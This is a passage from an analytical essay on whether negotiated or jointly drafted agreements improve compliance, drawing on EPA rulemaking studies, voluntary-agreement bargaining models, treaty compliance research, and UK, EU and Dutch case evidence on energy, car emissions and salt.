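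These ratings had no comparison group, so in the second phase Kerwin and Langbein put the same questions to people involved in six ordinary EPA rules. They matched these rules to the negotiated ones on features such as date, subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Freeman and Langbein report that participants in the negotiations gave more favourable answers on almost every point. The gap remained after allowing for the type of rule, the participants' affiliation and how much they thought the rule benefited their own organisation. Freeman and Langbein call this the legitimacy benefit, meaning that the people involved in making a rule find it more acceptable.

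Another comparison favoured negotiation less clearly. Coglianese quotes a draft of the second phase in which 85% of participants in negotiated rules and 76% in ordinary ones said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. He also notes gaps in the first-phase sample. Seven of its eight negotiations had ended successfully, and the researchers had dropped the bitterly disputed farmworker rule because they had trouble finding people to interview.

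Participants may also have rated the rules highly because they had worked hard on them. People who put effort into something tend to convince themselves it was worthwhile, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. Freeman and Langbein think this is largely beside the point, because participants were more satisfied whatever the reason. The bias might even be how joint drafting creates a sense of ownership. But ownership theory also depends on satisfied participants behaving differently afterwards, and the interviews did not cover their later behaviour.

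The table sets the main results side by side. The last row is the one that would test the claim most directly.

| Measure | Negotiated rules | Ordinary rules | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a final rule at the EPA | 1,013 days | 1,108 days | Conduct, mainly the agency's |
| Rules that parties challenged in court | 50% | 35% of significant rules under two statutes | Conduct of parties inside and outside the talks |
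| Participants who thought benefits at least equalled costs | 85% | 76% | Opinion |
| Compliance with the final rule | No figure | No figure | Conduct of the regulated parties |

Satisfaction was also uneven. In the negotiations, 41% of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence, compared with 8% of general business representatives. Freeman and Langbein note that the same disparity appeared under the ordinary procedure. However, Langbein (2002) compared the two procedures in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* and concluded that negotiation appeared more responsive to participants but might also produce more unequal outcomes. If influence creates ownership, joint drafting may create most of that ownership among the parties that already have the most resources.

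The two camps did not settle their dispute. Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules, and Coglianese (2001) answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that Harter had no credible evidence for this. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The interviews are reasonable evidence that people like a procedure that lets them influence the result, but the court records show that their organisations sued anyway.

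### Ownership that existed before the drafting

A party may also support a text because it wanted the policy before drafting began. This prior ownership is easy to mistake for created ownership, the commitment a party develops by helping to draft the text, because both occur alongside joint authorship, high satisfaction and good implementation. Only created ownership supports the claim that joint drafting makes parties more likely to keep their promises.

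The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank often lend to governments in instalments, on condition that the borrower carries out reforms such as reducing its budget deficit. Both institutions want borrowers to have "country ownership" of these programmes, but formal authorship is weak evidence of it. A government asking for an IMF loan sets out its planned policies in a letter in its own name, even if the Fund's staff pressed for most of them. The government may be desperate for money and have no intention of finishing the reforms, or it may have wanted them for years and welcome the loan as political cover.

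If drafting creates ownership, a lender should be able to improve implementation by spending more time drafting the programme with the borrower. If ownership mostly exists beforehand, that effort should add little, and the government's political support and the strength of its opponents should predict the outcome better. Economists usually cite Dollar and Svensson (2000) as evidence for the second view, because domestic politics predicted the success of World Bank reform loans and the Bank's own effort did not. They cite Ivanova and co-authors (2003) for much the same conclusion about IMF programmes.

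This seriously weakens the idea that a lender can create ownership by consulting more. It does not rule this out, because a lender's effort is different from joint drafting. Staff can spend months on a programme they write themselves, or let a capable finance ministry write its own in a few weeks. Lenders may also put more staff on programmes that are already failing, which would hide any benefit from the extra work unless researchers adjusted for it.

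Prior ownership could explain part of the satisfaction with negotiated rules too. Freeman and Langbein report that 76% of participants found it easy to decide to join, including some with a lot at stake and some attracted by a rare chance to influence policy. Matching rules by subject and complexity does not ensure that the parties were equally keen to reach agreement. The EPA could have dealt with this by using a lottery, like the one in the Brown experiment, to choose which suitable rules to negotiate, but it did not.

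If ownership mostly exists before drafting begins, governments should look for parties that already want the policy and not expect long talks to win over the rest. They should also expect a loan or joint text to add little to what those parties would have done anyway, although it may still help them overcome opponents at home or keep going when the policy becomes unpopular. If drafting creates ownership, even reluctant parties are worth bringing into the talks.

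The interviews with EPA negotiators give one hint of created ownership. Several said that a successful result mattered more to them the longer and harder the group worked and the better they got to know each other. But Kerwin and Langbein found that commitment to the process had no detectable effect of its own on how participants rated it overall. The negotiators also described a commitment to reaching an agreement, not to carrying it out, and they may have changed jobs or lost office before most of the work begins. Prior ownership may last longer if it rests on the organisation's own interests, but it can also fade when those interests change.

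## How negotiation changes the terms

Companies or governments that help to write an agreement also influence what it requires. Some researchers argue that the parties know their own costs, so the terms they help to write fit their circumstances and are cheaper to meet. Others argue that the parties bargain the terms down to roughly what they would have done anyway. Both views predict good compliance, so a high compliance rate cannot show which is right. They differ on the agreement's depth, which is how much it requires the parties to change their behavior.

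### The case for tailored terms

Regulations often prescribe a method, such as a particular chimney filter, as well as a result. A firm then cannot use a cheaper method to reach the same result. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, argues that a firm free to choose its method will pick the cheapest, so meeting a standard voluntarily should never cost more than meeting it under a mandatory rule. It may cost less even when the rule leaves the method open, because complying with a rule brings its own administrative costs.

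Segerson's main example is Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point, a system in which a food processor identifies the steps where contamination could get in and controls them. The US Department of Agriculture had recently made it compulsory in food processing plants, although some firms had already adopted it. Segerson assumes the voluntary and mandatory versions make food equally safe. If regulation is certain to follow, a firm does at least as well by acting first, since it pays no more and may earn some goodwill.

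If a firm expects no regulation or subsidy, it compares the voluntary system with doing nothing rather than with a mandatory rule. Suppose the system costs $1 million, adds $300,000 in profit on sales and reduces the firm's expected losses from contamination by $400,000. The firm will not adopt it, even if a mandatory version would have cost $1.5 million.

This argument supports flexible rules more than joint drafting. A government can impose a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the method to the firm, without letting firms help write it. Segerson acknowledges that a firm under such a standard can choose the cheapest method. Joint drafting has an added benefit when the right target depends on facts that firms hold, such as which chemicals have workable substitutes. But the OECD warns that firms can use the same knowledge to keep targets low. The Dutch covenants partly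 avoided this problem because industry could negotiate the means and the timetable but not the targets.

Segerson's food model also leaves out bargaining over the level of protection. She notes that such bargaining between firms and regulators can lead to low protection under some conditions. She expects better results for food than for pollution, because contaminated food harms a firm's own customers, who can stop buying if they recognise the risk, while pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the firm.

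### A model of the bargain

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, provide the standard model of such bargaining. A regulator and a firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a cut with probability p, which both sides know. This probability is the regulatory threat.

The firm accepts a voluntary cut if it costs no more than p times the cost of the mandatory cut. The regulator subtracts the firm's costs from the benefits to the public, and accepts if this net benefit is at least p times the net benefit of mandatory rules. Write B(a) for the public benefit of a cut of size a, V(a) for its cost under a voluntary agreement, M(a) for its cost under mandatory rules, and m for the mandatory level. The two conditions are then:

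- Firm: V(a) ≤ p × M(m)
- Regulator: B(a) − V(a) ≥ p × [B(m) − M(m)]

Suppose the benefit of a cut a is 24a, the mandatory cost is 12a² and the voluntary cost is 10a². Costs rise with the square of the cut because each further reduction is harder than the one before. A legislature that maximises the net benefit, 24a − 12a², will set the mandatory cut at 1. The benefit is then 24 and the firm pays 12, leaving a net benefit of 12.

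If the chance of legislation is 50%, the firm expects to pay 6 if the talks fail. It therefore accepts any cut for which 10a² is at most 6, or up to about 0.77. The regulator expects a net benefit of 6 if the talks fail, so it needs 24a − 10a² to be at least 6, which requires a cut of at least about 0.28. Both sides would accept any cut between these two levels. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker threat and for legislation that is certain to pass.

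| Chance of legislation | Average cut if talks fail | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.10 |

The firm always does what it agreed to, so a researcher who recorded only compliance would give the same perfect score to a cut of 0.05 and a cut of 1.10. The strength of the threat sets the range of possible cuts, and whoever has more bargaining power decides where in that range the agreement falls.

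If the firm has all the bargaining power and the chance of legislation is 50%, the firm and the regulator settle on a cut of 0.28, a little over half the average cut if talks failed. The regulator accepts this because it counts the firm's savings as a public gain, and the firm pays 0.8 instead of an expected 6. People who live near the factory get a benefit of 6.8, compared with an average of 12 if the regulator had pursued legislation.

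If the regulator has all the power, they settle at 0.77. The net benefit is 12.6, slightly more than legislation that was certain to pass would bring, because the smaller cut costs much less. The model is therefore consistent with both views of negotiation.

An agreement can also arise without any tailoring. Suppose the voluntary cut cost the firm as much as the mandatory one, 12a². With a 50% threat, the acceptable range would shrink only slightly, to between 0.29 and 0.71. The two sides can still agree because costs rise steeply with the size of the cut, so a guaranteed moderate cut costs the firm less than a 50% chance of a large one. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, prove a similar result for a broad class of costs and benefits and conclude that even a small flaw in the legislative process is enough to produce an agreement.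 An agreement between a government and an industry is therefore weak evidence that they wrote better terms than the government would have written alone.

Segerson and Miceli (1997) report in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier version of their work, that a stronger threat generally leads to a larger voluntary cut. If the threat is strong enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but this is not guaranteed.

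### What weakens the threat

Segerson and Miceli take the threat of legislation as given, but firms and regulators can both influence it. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can make legislation more likely by using resources to gather evidence and persuade legislators. The firm can cut some pollution on its own before the talks begin. This leaves the regulator with less to gain from legislation, so it puts less effort into pursuing it.

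To illustrate with the earlier example, suppose that raising the chance of legislation to p costs the regulator 12p². If the firm makes no early cut, the regulator gains 12 if the law passes, and its best choice is a 50% chance. If the firm first makes a cut of 0.2, at a cost of 0.4, the law would add only 7.6, and the regulator's best choice falls to about 32%. The largest cut the firm would then agree to falls from 0.77 to about 0.64.

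Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that this kind of self-regulation makes society worse off when a voluntary agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. They also assume that the regulator wants what is best for the public, and acknowledge that this is why their agreements improve on legislation. A minister who mainly wants an announcement before an election might accept a cut well below the smallest one in the table.

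Other economists who include politics in their models reach different conclusions about whether agreements help. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby determines the chance of legislation, and an agreement that improves on the mandatory quota still emerges. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less optimistic about schemes that offer firms publicity and modest technical help. He suggests that governments may use these weak tools when political opposition rules out an environmental tax, in which case the same opposition explains both why the government wanted an agreement and why the agreement is weak.

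Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that when a whole industry negotiates, the firm most opposed to environmental controls essentially determines the outcome. A text that every firm will sign therefore tends towards terms that firm would accept, and the others can comply easily. Some firms may also be able to stay out and leave the work to others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must reach a joint target to avoid an emissions tax, and find that some firms still have a reason to take part when others do not. Participants could then have a perfect compliance record while a large part of the industry did nothing.

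All these results are theoretical, and each depends on how the model describes politics. In every model, however, firms give up little in negotiations unless something worse is likely to happen if the talks fail. A later review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when combined with a strong regulatory threat.

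### Why states keep the treaties they write

Treaties are a large source of negotiated terms, because international law generally binds a state only with its consent. Most treaties are legally binding, but few have a body that can force a state to perform, so in practice they resemble non-binding agreements. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known argument that states mostly keep their treaties anyway.

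They do not claim to have measured compliance, and they think nobody can calculate a general rate. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption and give reasons for it. Officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing its pros and cons each time, and governments, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law. A treaty is also likely to suit the states that signed it.

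Before international talks begin, agencies within each government argue over the national position. The American position on the 1985 ozone convention, for instance, needed clearance from the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the EPA, NASA and several other bodies. Governments then negotiate with each other, often for years. Chayes and Chayes think states can discover and revise their interests along the way, so the final text reflects what they have come to want.

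The officials who negotiate a treaty may also have to run it. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose meetings for most of its first decade resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. For these officials, Hudec wrote, "violation of rules they had helped to write could not help being personally embarrassing". He clearly describes a sense of ownership created by drafting, but this is one scholar's impression, and it does not compare these officials with others who had no part in the drafting. It also suggests that the effect is limited to the individuals involved and fades as they retire.

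Chayes and Chayes attribute most violations to vague wording, limited resources or changed circumstances, and few to deliberate cheating. Where violations are widespread, they suspect that the original bargain did not reflect the interests of the states that must follow it. By the same reasoning, good compliance is a sign that the terms suit those states, but terms can also suit them by requiring very little. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that governments may settle for a looser text when they doubt that everyone will comply, and that whale stocks collapsed under quotas that the whaling states officially met in full.

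They reply that a loose text may be the start of more serious cooperation. The ozone treaties support this view. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985, specific cuts in 1987 and deeper ones in 1990.

### The search for deep treaties without enforcement

The tariff model of Downs and colleagues predicts shallow terms wherever punishment is weak. They looked for treaties that required large changes without providing for enforcement and found few. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, at a time when the United States was not building any. The second let land-based missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40% between signing and 1985. Even the 1987 ozone cuts may have been shallow. Downs and colleagues cite two economists who concluded that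 the treaty formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more demanding and was followed less closely. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%, and Japan broke the rules systematically, often in secret.

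Trade policy gives the opposite example. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization, rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member votes to stop them. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without this change.

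Some treaties count against the theory of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need strong enforcement. The agreement to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the first strategic arms reduction treaty, which cut warheads by about 40%, were both deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist, so nobody can tell how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties. This is a fair point, but it shows how hard their theory is to test, because a sceptic can explain away almost any deep treaty by changing the guess about what would have happened without it.

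### Whether signing changes anything

A selection effect can also produce good compliance, and political scientists have debated how much it does so for Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting it or punish them for declining.

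Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26% of the years observed, compared with about 76% for the others. After adjusting for measurable differences between countries, Simmons still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. She argues that accepting the article raises expectations in financial markets, and that a government would hurt its reputation by disappointing them.

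von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data and looked at what governments did before they signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years beforehand. In those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of governments that had already signed. This follows from how the IMF works, because its staff usually encourage a member to accept the article only once it has removed most of its restrictions.

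von Stein therefore thinks the article mostly screens, meaning that it identifies governments that were going to keep their payments open anyway. She developed a statistical method to allow for differences that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. With that adjustment, the legal commitment appeared to have little power of its own to constrain behaviour.

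Simmons and Hopkins (2005) dispute her reasoning in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also object that her method relies on strong statistical assumptions, and report that selection bias accounts for little of the difference between the two sets of results.

The fall in restrictions before signing is also ambiguous. If a government removed its restrictions to qualify, the treaty changed the government's behaviour before signing, and a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would miss that effect. But the share of signatories with restrictions rose somewhat about two years after signing, which we would not expect if the commitment bound them tightly. The evidence shows that Simmons's original estimate is probably too high, but not that the true effect is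 zero.

Article VIII can be used to test the effect of joining an agreement but not of drafting one, because its text dates from the 1940s and most members did not help write it. It therefore resembles the EU's EMAS scheme, except that it is legally binding.

### Ambition without legal force

Legal force may itself make terms less ambitious, because a government that could be accused of breaking the law has a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Scholars usually cite a 1998 volume on environmental commitments, edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, for the finding that governments often accept more ambitious targets in non-binding instruments than in binding ones.

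This seems to conflict with Downs and colleagues, who would expect shallow terms where nobody can punish a breach. But they assume that states sign only what they expect to keep. If missing a non-binding target has few consequences, a government can sign an ambitious one without being sure it can meet it. As with the 10% and 30% pollution cuts compared earlier, a government that falls well short of an ambitious target can still achieve more than one that fully meets a modest target.

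If the finding is right, it supports non-binding agreements but counts against the claim that parties implement them more consistently. Ambitious targets that parties can miss without penalty should produce lower compliance, even where they produce more change. The finding also does not isolate any effect of joint drafting, because governments negotiate both binding and non-binding agreements. The freedom to miss a target also helps governments that never intended to pursue it, and an outsider cannot tell from the text at signing which governments those are.

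## Negotiated and imposed targets in the same industry

A good compliance record can result from terms that are well tailored or from terms that are loose. Distinguishing these explanations requires measurements of what firms did in an industry that has faced both negotiated and imposed terms. No government has deliberately run such a trial. Four episodes in Europe come fairly close, but in each, something else changed along with who wrote the terms.

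### A tax discount in return for a target

In April 2001 the British government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. To protect energy-intensive industries from foreign competition, the government also offered some of them Climate Change Agreements. A plant that joined accepted a target for its energy use or carbon emissions and paid only a fifth of the tax, so its bill rose by about 3%.

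The government and each trade association first agreed a target for the whole sector in 2010, with interim targets every two years. Single plants or groups of plants, which the scheme called target units, then took on their own targets. Forty-four sectors signed. A unit that missed its target could lose the discount, so these agreements gave firms a stronger incentive to comply than the German industry pledge on greenhouse gases did.

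On paper, the agreements were very successful. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, report that 88% of target units complied in the first two-year period, 98% in the second and 99% in the third. By the end of 2002, the sectors reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, well above the 2010 target of 2.5 million. A collapse in steel production accounted for 2.6 million tonnes of the savings, but overcompliance was substantial even without steel.

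Martin and colleagues give several reasons to think the targets were loose. The average target was an 11% improvement in energy efficiency between 2000 and 2010. The government expected 4.8% without the agreements, so firms would have needed another 6.2 points to meet the target. But another forecast put the improvement for all UK industry at 9.5%, leaving only 1.5 points, and a third put it at 11.5% with the levy included, leaving none.

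Sectors could also choose their baseline year. More than two thirds chose a year before 2000, and some went back to 1990, so they could count savings they had made before the scheme existed. Officials could adjust a target afterwards if a firm's output fell or its products changed. A unit that missed its target kept the discount if its sector as a whole met its own, as about 250 units did in 2004. Firms could also cover a shortfall by buying emission allowances for less than the full tax would have cost.

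### What the plants did

Martin and colleagues compared plants that paid the full levy with plants that had an agreement to measure the effect on energy use. A simple comparison would be biased by selection, because plants with agreements were older, larger and more energy-intensive. Plants that expected their energy use to fall also had more reason to join, since they would meet their targets without trying.

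The researchers avoided much of this problem by using a rule that only plants covered by an earlier pollution law could join. For example, making glass containers and recycling them both take a lot of energy, but only making them pollutes enough to be covered by that law, so recyclers had to pay the full tax. Eligibility therefore did not depend on a plant's plans for its energy use. Before the levy, energy spending, electricity use and employment had grown at similar rates in eligible and ineligible plants.

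The researchers then compared how the two groups changed after 2001, using a production survey of 6,886 plants and a fuel survey of 1,079. Electricity use fell by about 7% more in ineligible plants than in eligible ones. But eligibility changed a plant's chance of paying the full tax by only about a third, because many eligible plants never joined and some that the researchers had counted as ineligible did get the discount. Adjusting for this roughly triples the difference, giving a final estimate that paying the full tax cut a plant's electricity use by 22.6% compared with having an agreement.

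| Outcome | Plants paying the full tax, compared with plants in an agreement | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 22.6% lower | Yes |
| Energy spending as a share of output | 18% lower | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 8.4% lower | No |
| Total energy use | 1.5% lower | No |
| Employment | 8.2% higher | No |

The plants that had promised nothing therefore cut their electricity use more than the plants with near-perfect compliance. The evidence on total energy use is much weaker. The estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a fifth, so the study cannot show whether the taxed plants used less energy overall or replaced some of their electricity with gas and coal. Nearly half of the fall in energy spending as a share of output comes from a rise in output, which may partly reflect higher prices.

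Martin and colleagues conclude that the full tax cut carbon dioxide emissions by between 8.4% and 22.6%. They get the upper figure by assuming that emissions fell by the same percentage as electricity use. This overstates the cut, because the plants also burned gas, coal and oil, and using less electricity doesn't reduce emissions from those fuels.

The study also can't show that the agreements achieved nothing. It measures the gap between two policies, and any savings from the negotiated targets would narrow that gap. If there were such savings, the full tax saved more than the estimate suggests. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of negotiation, because the plants that negotiated paid a much lower tax. In a fair test, every plant would pay the same tax and have the same target, negotiated for some and imposed on others.

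Other researchers judged the agreements more favourably. Ekins and Etheridge argued in 2006 that the levy and the agreements together saved more carbon than the levy would have saved without discounts, because the agreements made managers look for cheap savings they had overlooked. As Martin and colleagues point out, this conclusion depends on the government's low forecast of the savings firms would have made anyway. A Danish study by Bjørner and Jensen found that negotiated agreements improved energy efficiency, but it did not account for the possibility that firms joined because they already expected to use less energy.

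The British result is hard to explain with Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, in which a strong threat produces ambitious terms. The alternative to an agreement was a tax already written into law, about as strong a threat as a government can make. The government probably did not want to bargain hard because it feared damaging industries that compete abroad. The discount cost it an estimated £366 million a year in revenue, or 44% of what the levy raised in 2003. Martin and colleagues found no sign that the full tax reduced employment or closed plants, although their method could have missed small effects.

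### Carbon dioxide from new cars

In 1998 the European carmakers' association negotiated a non-binding target with the European Commission, under which new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. New cars averaged more than 150 grams that year. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation that limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars and set fines for manufacturers that exceeded their limit.

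The binding rule looks clearly more effective, because carmakers had missed their own target before they faced a law. Reynaert's (2021) *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* studied how carmakers responded to the regulation, which aimed to cut emissions by 18% by 2015. Using car market data from 1998 to 2011, he found that firms reduced their cars' emission ratings by 14%, several years before the standard applied in full.

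However, a rating comes from a laboratory test, and a manufacturer can tune a car to do well in the test without making it burn less fuel on the road. Reynaert found that firms cut their ratings partly by adopting better technology and partly by gaming the tests, rather than by selling smaller cars or shifting their sales towards cleaner models. He concludes that the standard missed its emission target.

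Suppose a car's rating falls from 160 grams to 138, a cut of about 14%. If half of that comes from tuning the car to the test, its emissions on the road fall by only 11 grams, or about 7%, but the manufacturer's official record still includes the full 14% cut.

The 1998 promise also relied on laboratory ratings, so the carmakers could have gamed the tests under either arrangement. But a fine gives a manufacturer an extra reason to want a good rating, whether or not the car is cleaner. If the authority measures the wrong thing, making a target binding can therefore improve recorded compliance more than it improves what firms do.

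Reynaert estimated that the standard did more harm than good overall, counting the effects on buyers, manufacturers and the environment. Stricter enforcement would have forced firms to adopt more expensive technology, which would have raised prices and reduced profits further. But Reynaert calculated that the extra cut in emissions would have made the policy worthwhile.

The car case is a weak test of joint drafting. The EU applied each arrangement to the whole industry, so researchers have no comparison group, and fuel prices, car taxes and buyers' tastes changed between the two periods. Reynaert evaluated the regulation, not the agreement that preceded it. The regulation was also not purely imposed. He attributes its design and weak enforcement to the political environment in the EU, so carmakers could benefit from the bargaining over a text without signing it.

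### Salt in English food

English food policy fits the question better, because neither of its two arrangements was binding. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent government body, set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 to 6 grams a day by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency consulted the food industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food. Companies did not have to meet them, but ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if too few did.

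The agency also checked the results by keeping a database of the salt in processed foods and running national surveys in which volunteers collected all their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure how much salt people eat. Between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%. The agency ran a publicity campaign at the same time, and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34% to 43%.

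In March 2011 a new government started the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promising "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Industry now had a much larger part in writing the terms. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis, counts 16 representatives of major companies among the 21 members of the scheme's main steering group in 2013. In the alcohol group, 11 of the 15 members came from alcohol companies or their trade associations.

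Anthony Laverty and co-authors (2019) compared salt intake under the two arrangements. They used five urine surveys of adults aged 19 to 64, from 2000–01 to 2014, and tested whether the trend changed in 2011. Men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year from 2003 to 2010, and by 0.11 grams a year after that. Among women the annual fall slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07. Both changes were statistically significant. By 2014 men were eating about 0.3 grams a day more than the earlier trend implied, or roughly 3% of their intake.

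The researchers then fed the two trends into a simulation of the English population and estimated that the slowdown would lead to about 26,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke between 2019 and 2025 if the scheme continued unchanged. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line. When they assumed that the fall would have levelled off by itself, the estimate dropped to 14,000.

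Outside scientists raised the same problem in *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, a collection of comments from the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. The physiologist Alun Hughes calls the straight-line assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist, suggests that the fall slowed because many people dislike food with less salt. The easiest cuts may also have come first, as they may have in German industry before 1990. Only two of the five surveys were done after the change, and in one of the five only 43% of the people invited took part.

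Even if the new scheme did cause the slowdown, the change in who wrote the targets may not be the reason. The government also gave up its independent monitoring, and nobody was seriously threatening to legislate any more. The companies at first remained committed to the agency's existing targets for 2012, and industry set its own only afterwards. Part of the slowdown may therefore have happened while the agency's targets were still in place, which would suggest that it came from the weaker monitoring and the weaker threat of legislation rather than from who wrote the targets. Surveys were done only in 2011 and 2014, so nobody can tell how large that part was.

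### How many pledges changed anything

The salt surveys cannot show which companies acted because of the scheme. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, tried to find out by reading the plans and annual progress reports that each signatory was supposed to submit for its pledge. The researchers collected these documents for six food pledges in November 2013.

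Two researchers independently rated whether the scheme could have prompted the actions in each plan, and a third stepped in where they disagreed. A plan to add 10% more vegetables to a company's dishes by a certain date would count as a result of the scheme. If a company wrote that it had already cut saturated fat in 80% of its products and would now do the rest, the scheme had possibly prompted the remaining work. A company that said it had been reducing calories for years would get no credit.

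The researchers judged that 37% of the actions were clearly under way regardless of the scheme and that another 37% possibly were, so at most about a quarter were clearly new. The method favours the scheme, because the researchers took the plans at face value and companies have reason to present old projects as new ones. But some of the work already under way may have been a response to the FSA's targets, in which case it should be credited to the earlier non-binding scheme.

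Compliance was almost impossible to measure. Many progress reports were missing from the scheme's website, and the Department of Health told the researchers that companies' 2014 reports had overwritten those for 2013. The department did not ask for delivery plans for the pledge on food labels.

The terms were weak as well. Knai and colleagues reviewed the research on diet and found that the pledges left out the most effective measures, such as changing food prices, restricting marketing and reducing sugar. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* describes the same pattern across the whole scheme, with partners preferring to give consumers information over taking steps more likely to change what they bought. We would expect this pattern if companies use their part in drafting to choose undemanding terms. Companies may still have felt some ownership of the pledges, but commitment to a measure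 such as printing calorie counts on menus would do little for public health.

The previous salt targets expired at the end of 2017, and the government later set new ones for 2024. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* models the public health benefits, but their size depends on whether companies follow the targets.

### The Dutch energy agreements

The most favourable evidence for negotiation comes from the Netherlands, where long-term agreements with industry became the main policy for saving energy in 1992. In *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?*, Rietbergen, Farla and Blok (2002) concluded that between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing were due to the agreements.

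They reached this estimate in two ways. The first looked at how the agreements had changed individual firms' investment decisions and added up the energy saved. The second compared the total improvement that firms reported with a model of what would have happened under business as usual. The two methods have different weaknesses, so using both makes the result more credible than using either alone, but neither compares firms that signed with similar firms that did not.

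According to the covenant that the Dutch government and industry signed in 2008 (RVO, 2008), the earlier agreements improved energy efficiency by an average of 2% a year over 15 years, well above the national average. If a quarter to a half of that was additional, as estimated, the agreements added between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year. Over 15 years this would cut energy use per unit of output by between 7% and 14%, a substantial effect for a policy that firms helped to write.

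Negotiation may not deserve all the credit for the Dutch result, the best for negotiated terms. A presentation by the Dutch agency responsible for the agreements, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) hosts, describes them as a way to refund an energy tax to firms, much like the British discount. The agency based its annual results on progress reports that the firms had to submit. And although the 2008 covenant asks only for best efforts, most Dutch environmental agreements of the 1990s were legally binding.

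The difference between the Dutch and British results may also be partly due to different methods. Researchers who compared reported British savings with a business-as-usual forecast also found large effects, but these shrank when Martin and colleagues compared plants with other plants. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent comparison for the first Dutch agreements, so we don't know whether their effect would shrink as well.

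A later Dutch agreement appears to have had less effect. Its 1,160 firms were supposed to improve their energy efficiency by 30% between 2005 and 2020. The consultancy Trinomics found that they improved by 2.1% a year up to 2011, roughly on schedule, but that the agreement's contribution was limited. More than half of the reported savings came from renewable energy, which lowers a firm's use of fossil fuels but does not make its machines more efficient.

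After 2013, the government tightened its agreements with large energy users that also take part in the EU's carbon market. Officials began compulsory checks on progress, and firms that fell behind could lose the benefits of taking part in the agreements, according to the IEA's *Long-Term Agreements (MEE) on Energy Efficiency with industrial enterprises*. This suggests that the government did not fully trust firms to keep promises just because they had helped to write them.

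### The cases side by side

The table lists each arrangement separately, including the imposed ones. The last two columns are often far apart.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the terms | Legal force | Monitoring | Recorded compliance | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Agreements | Government and industry | Firms could lose a tax discount | Sector reports, which consultants assessed | 88%, rising to 99% | Probably small |
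| UK levy at the full rate | Government | Binding tax | Collected with energy bills | No target to meet | 22.6% less electricity than under an agreement; total energy use unclear |
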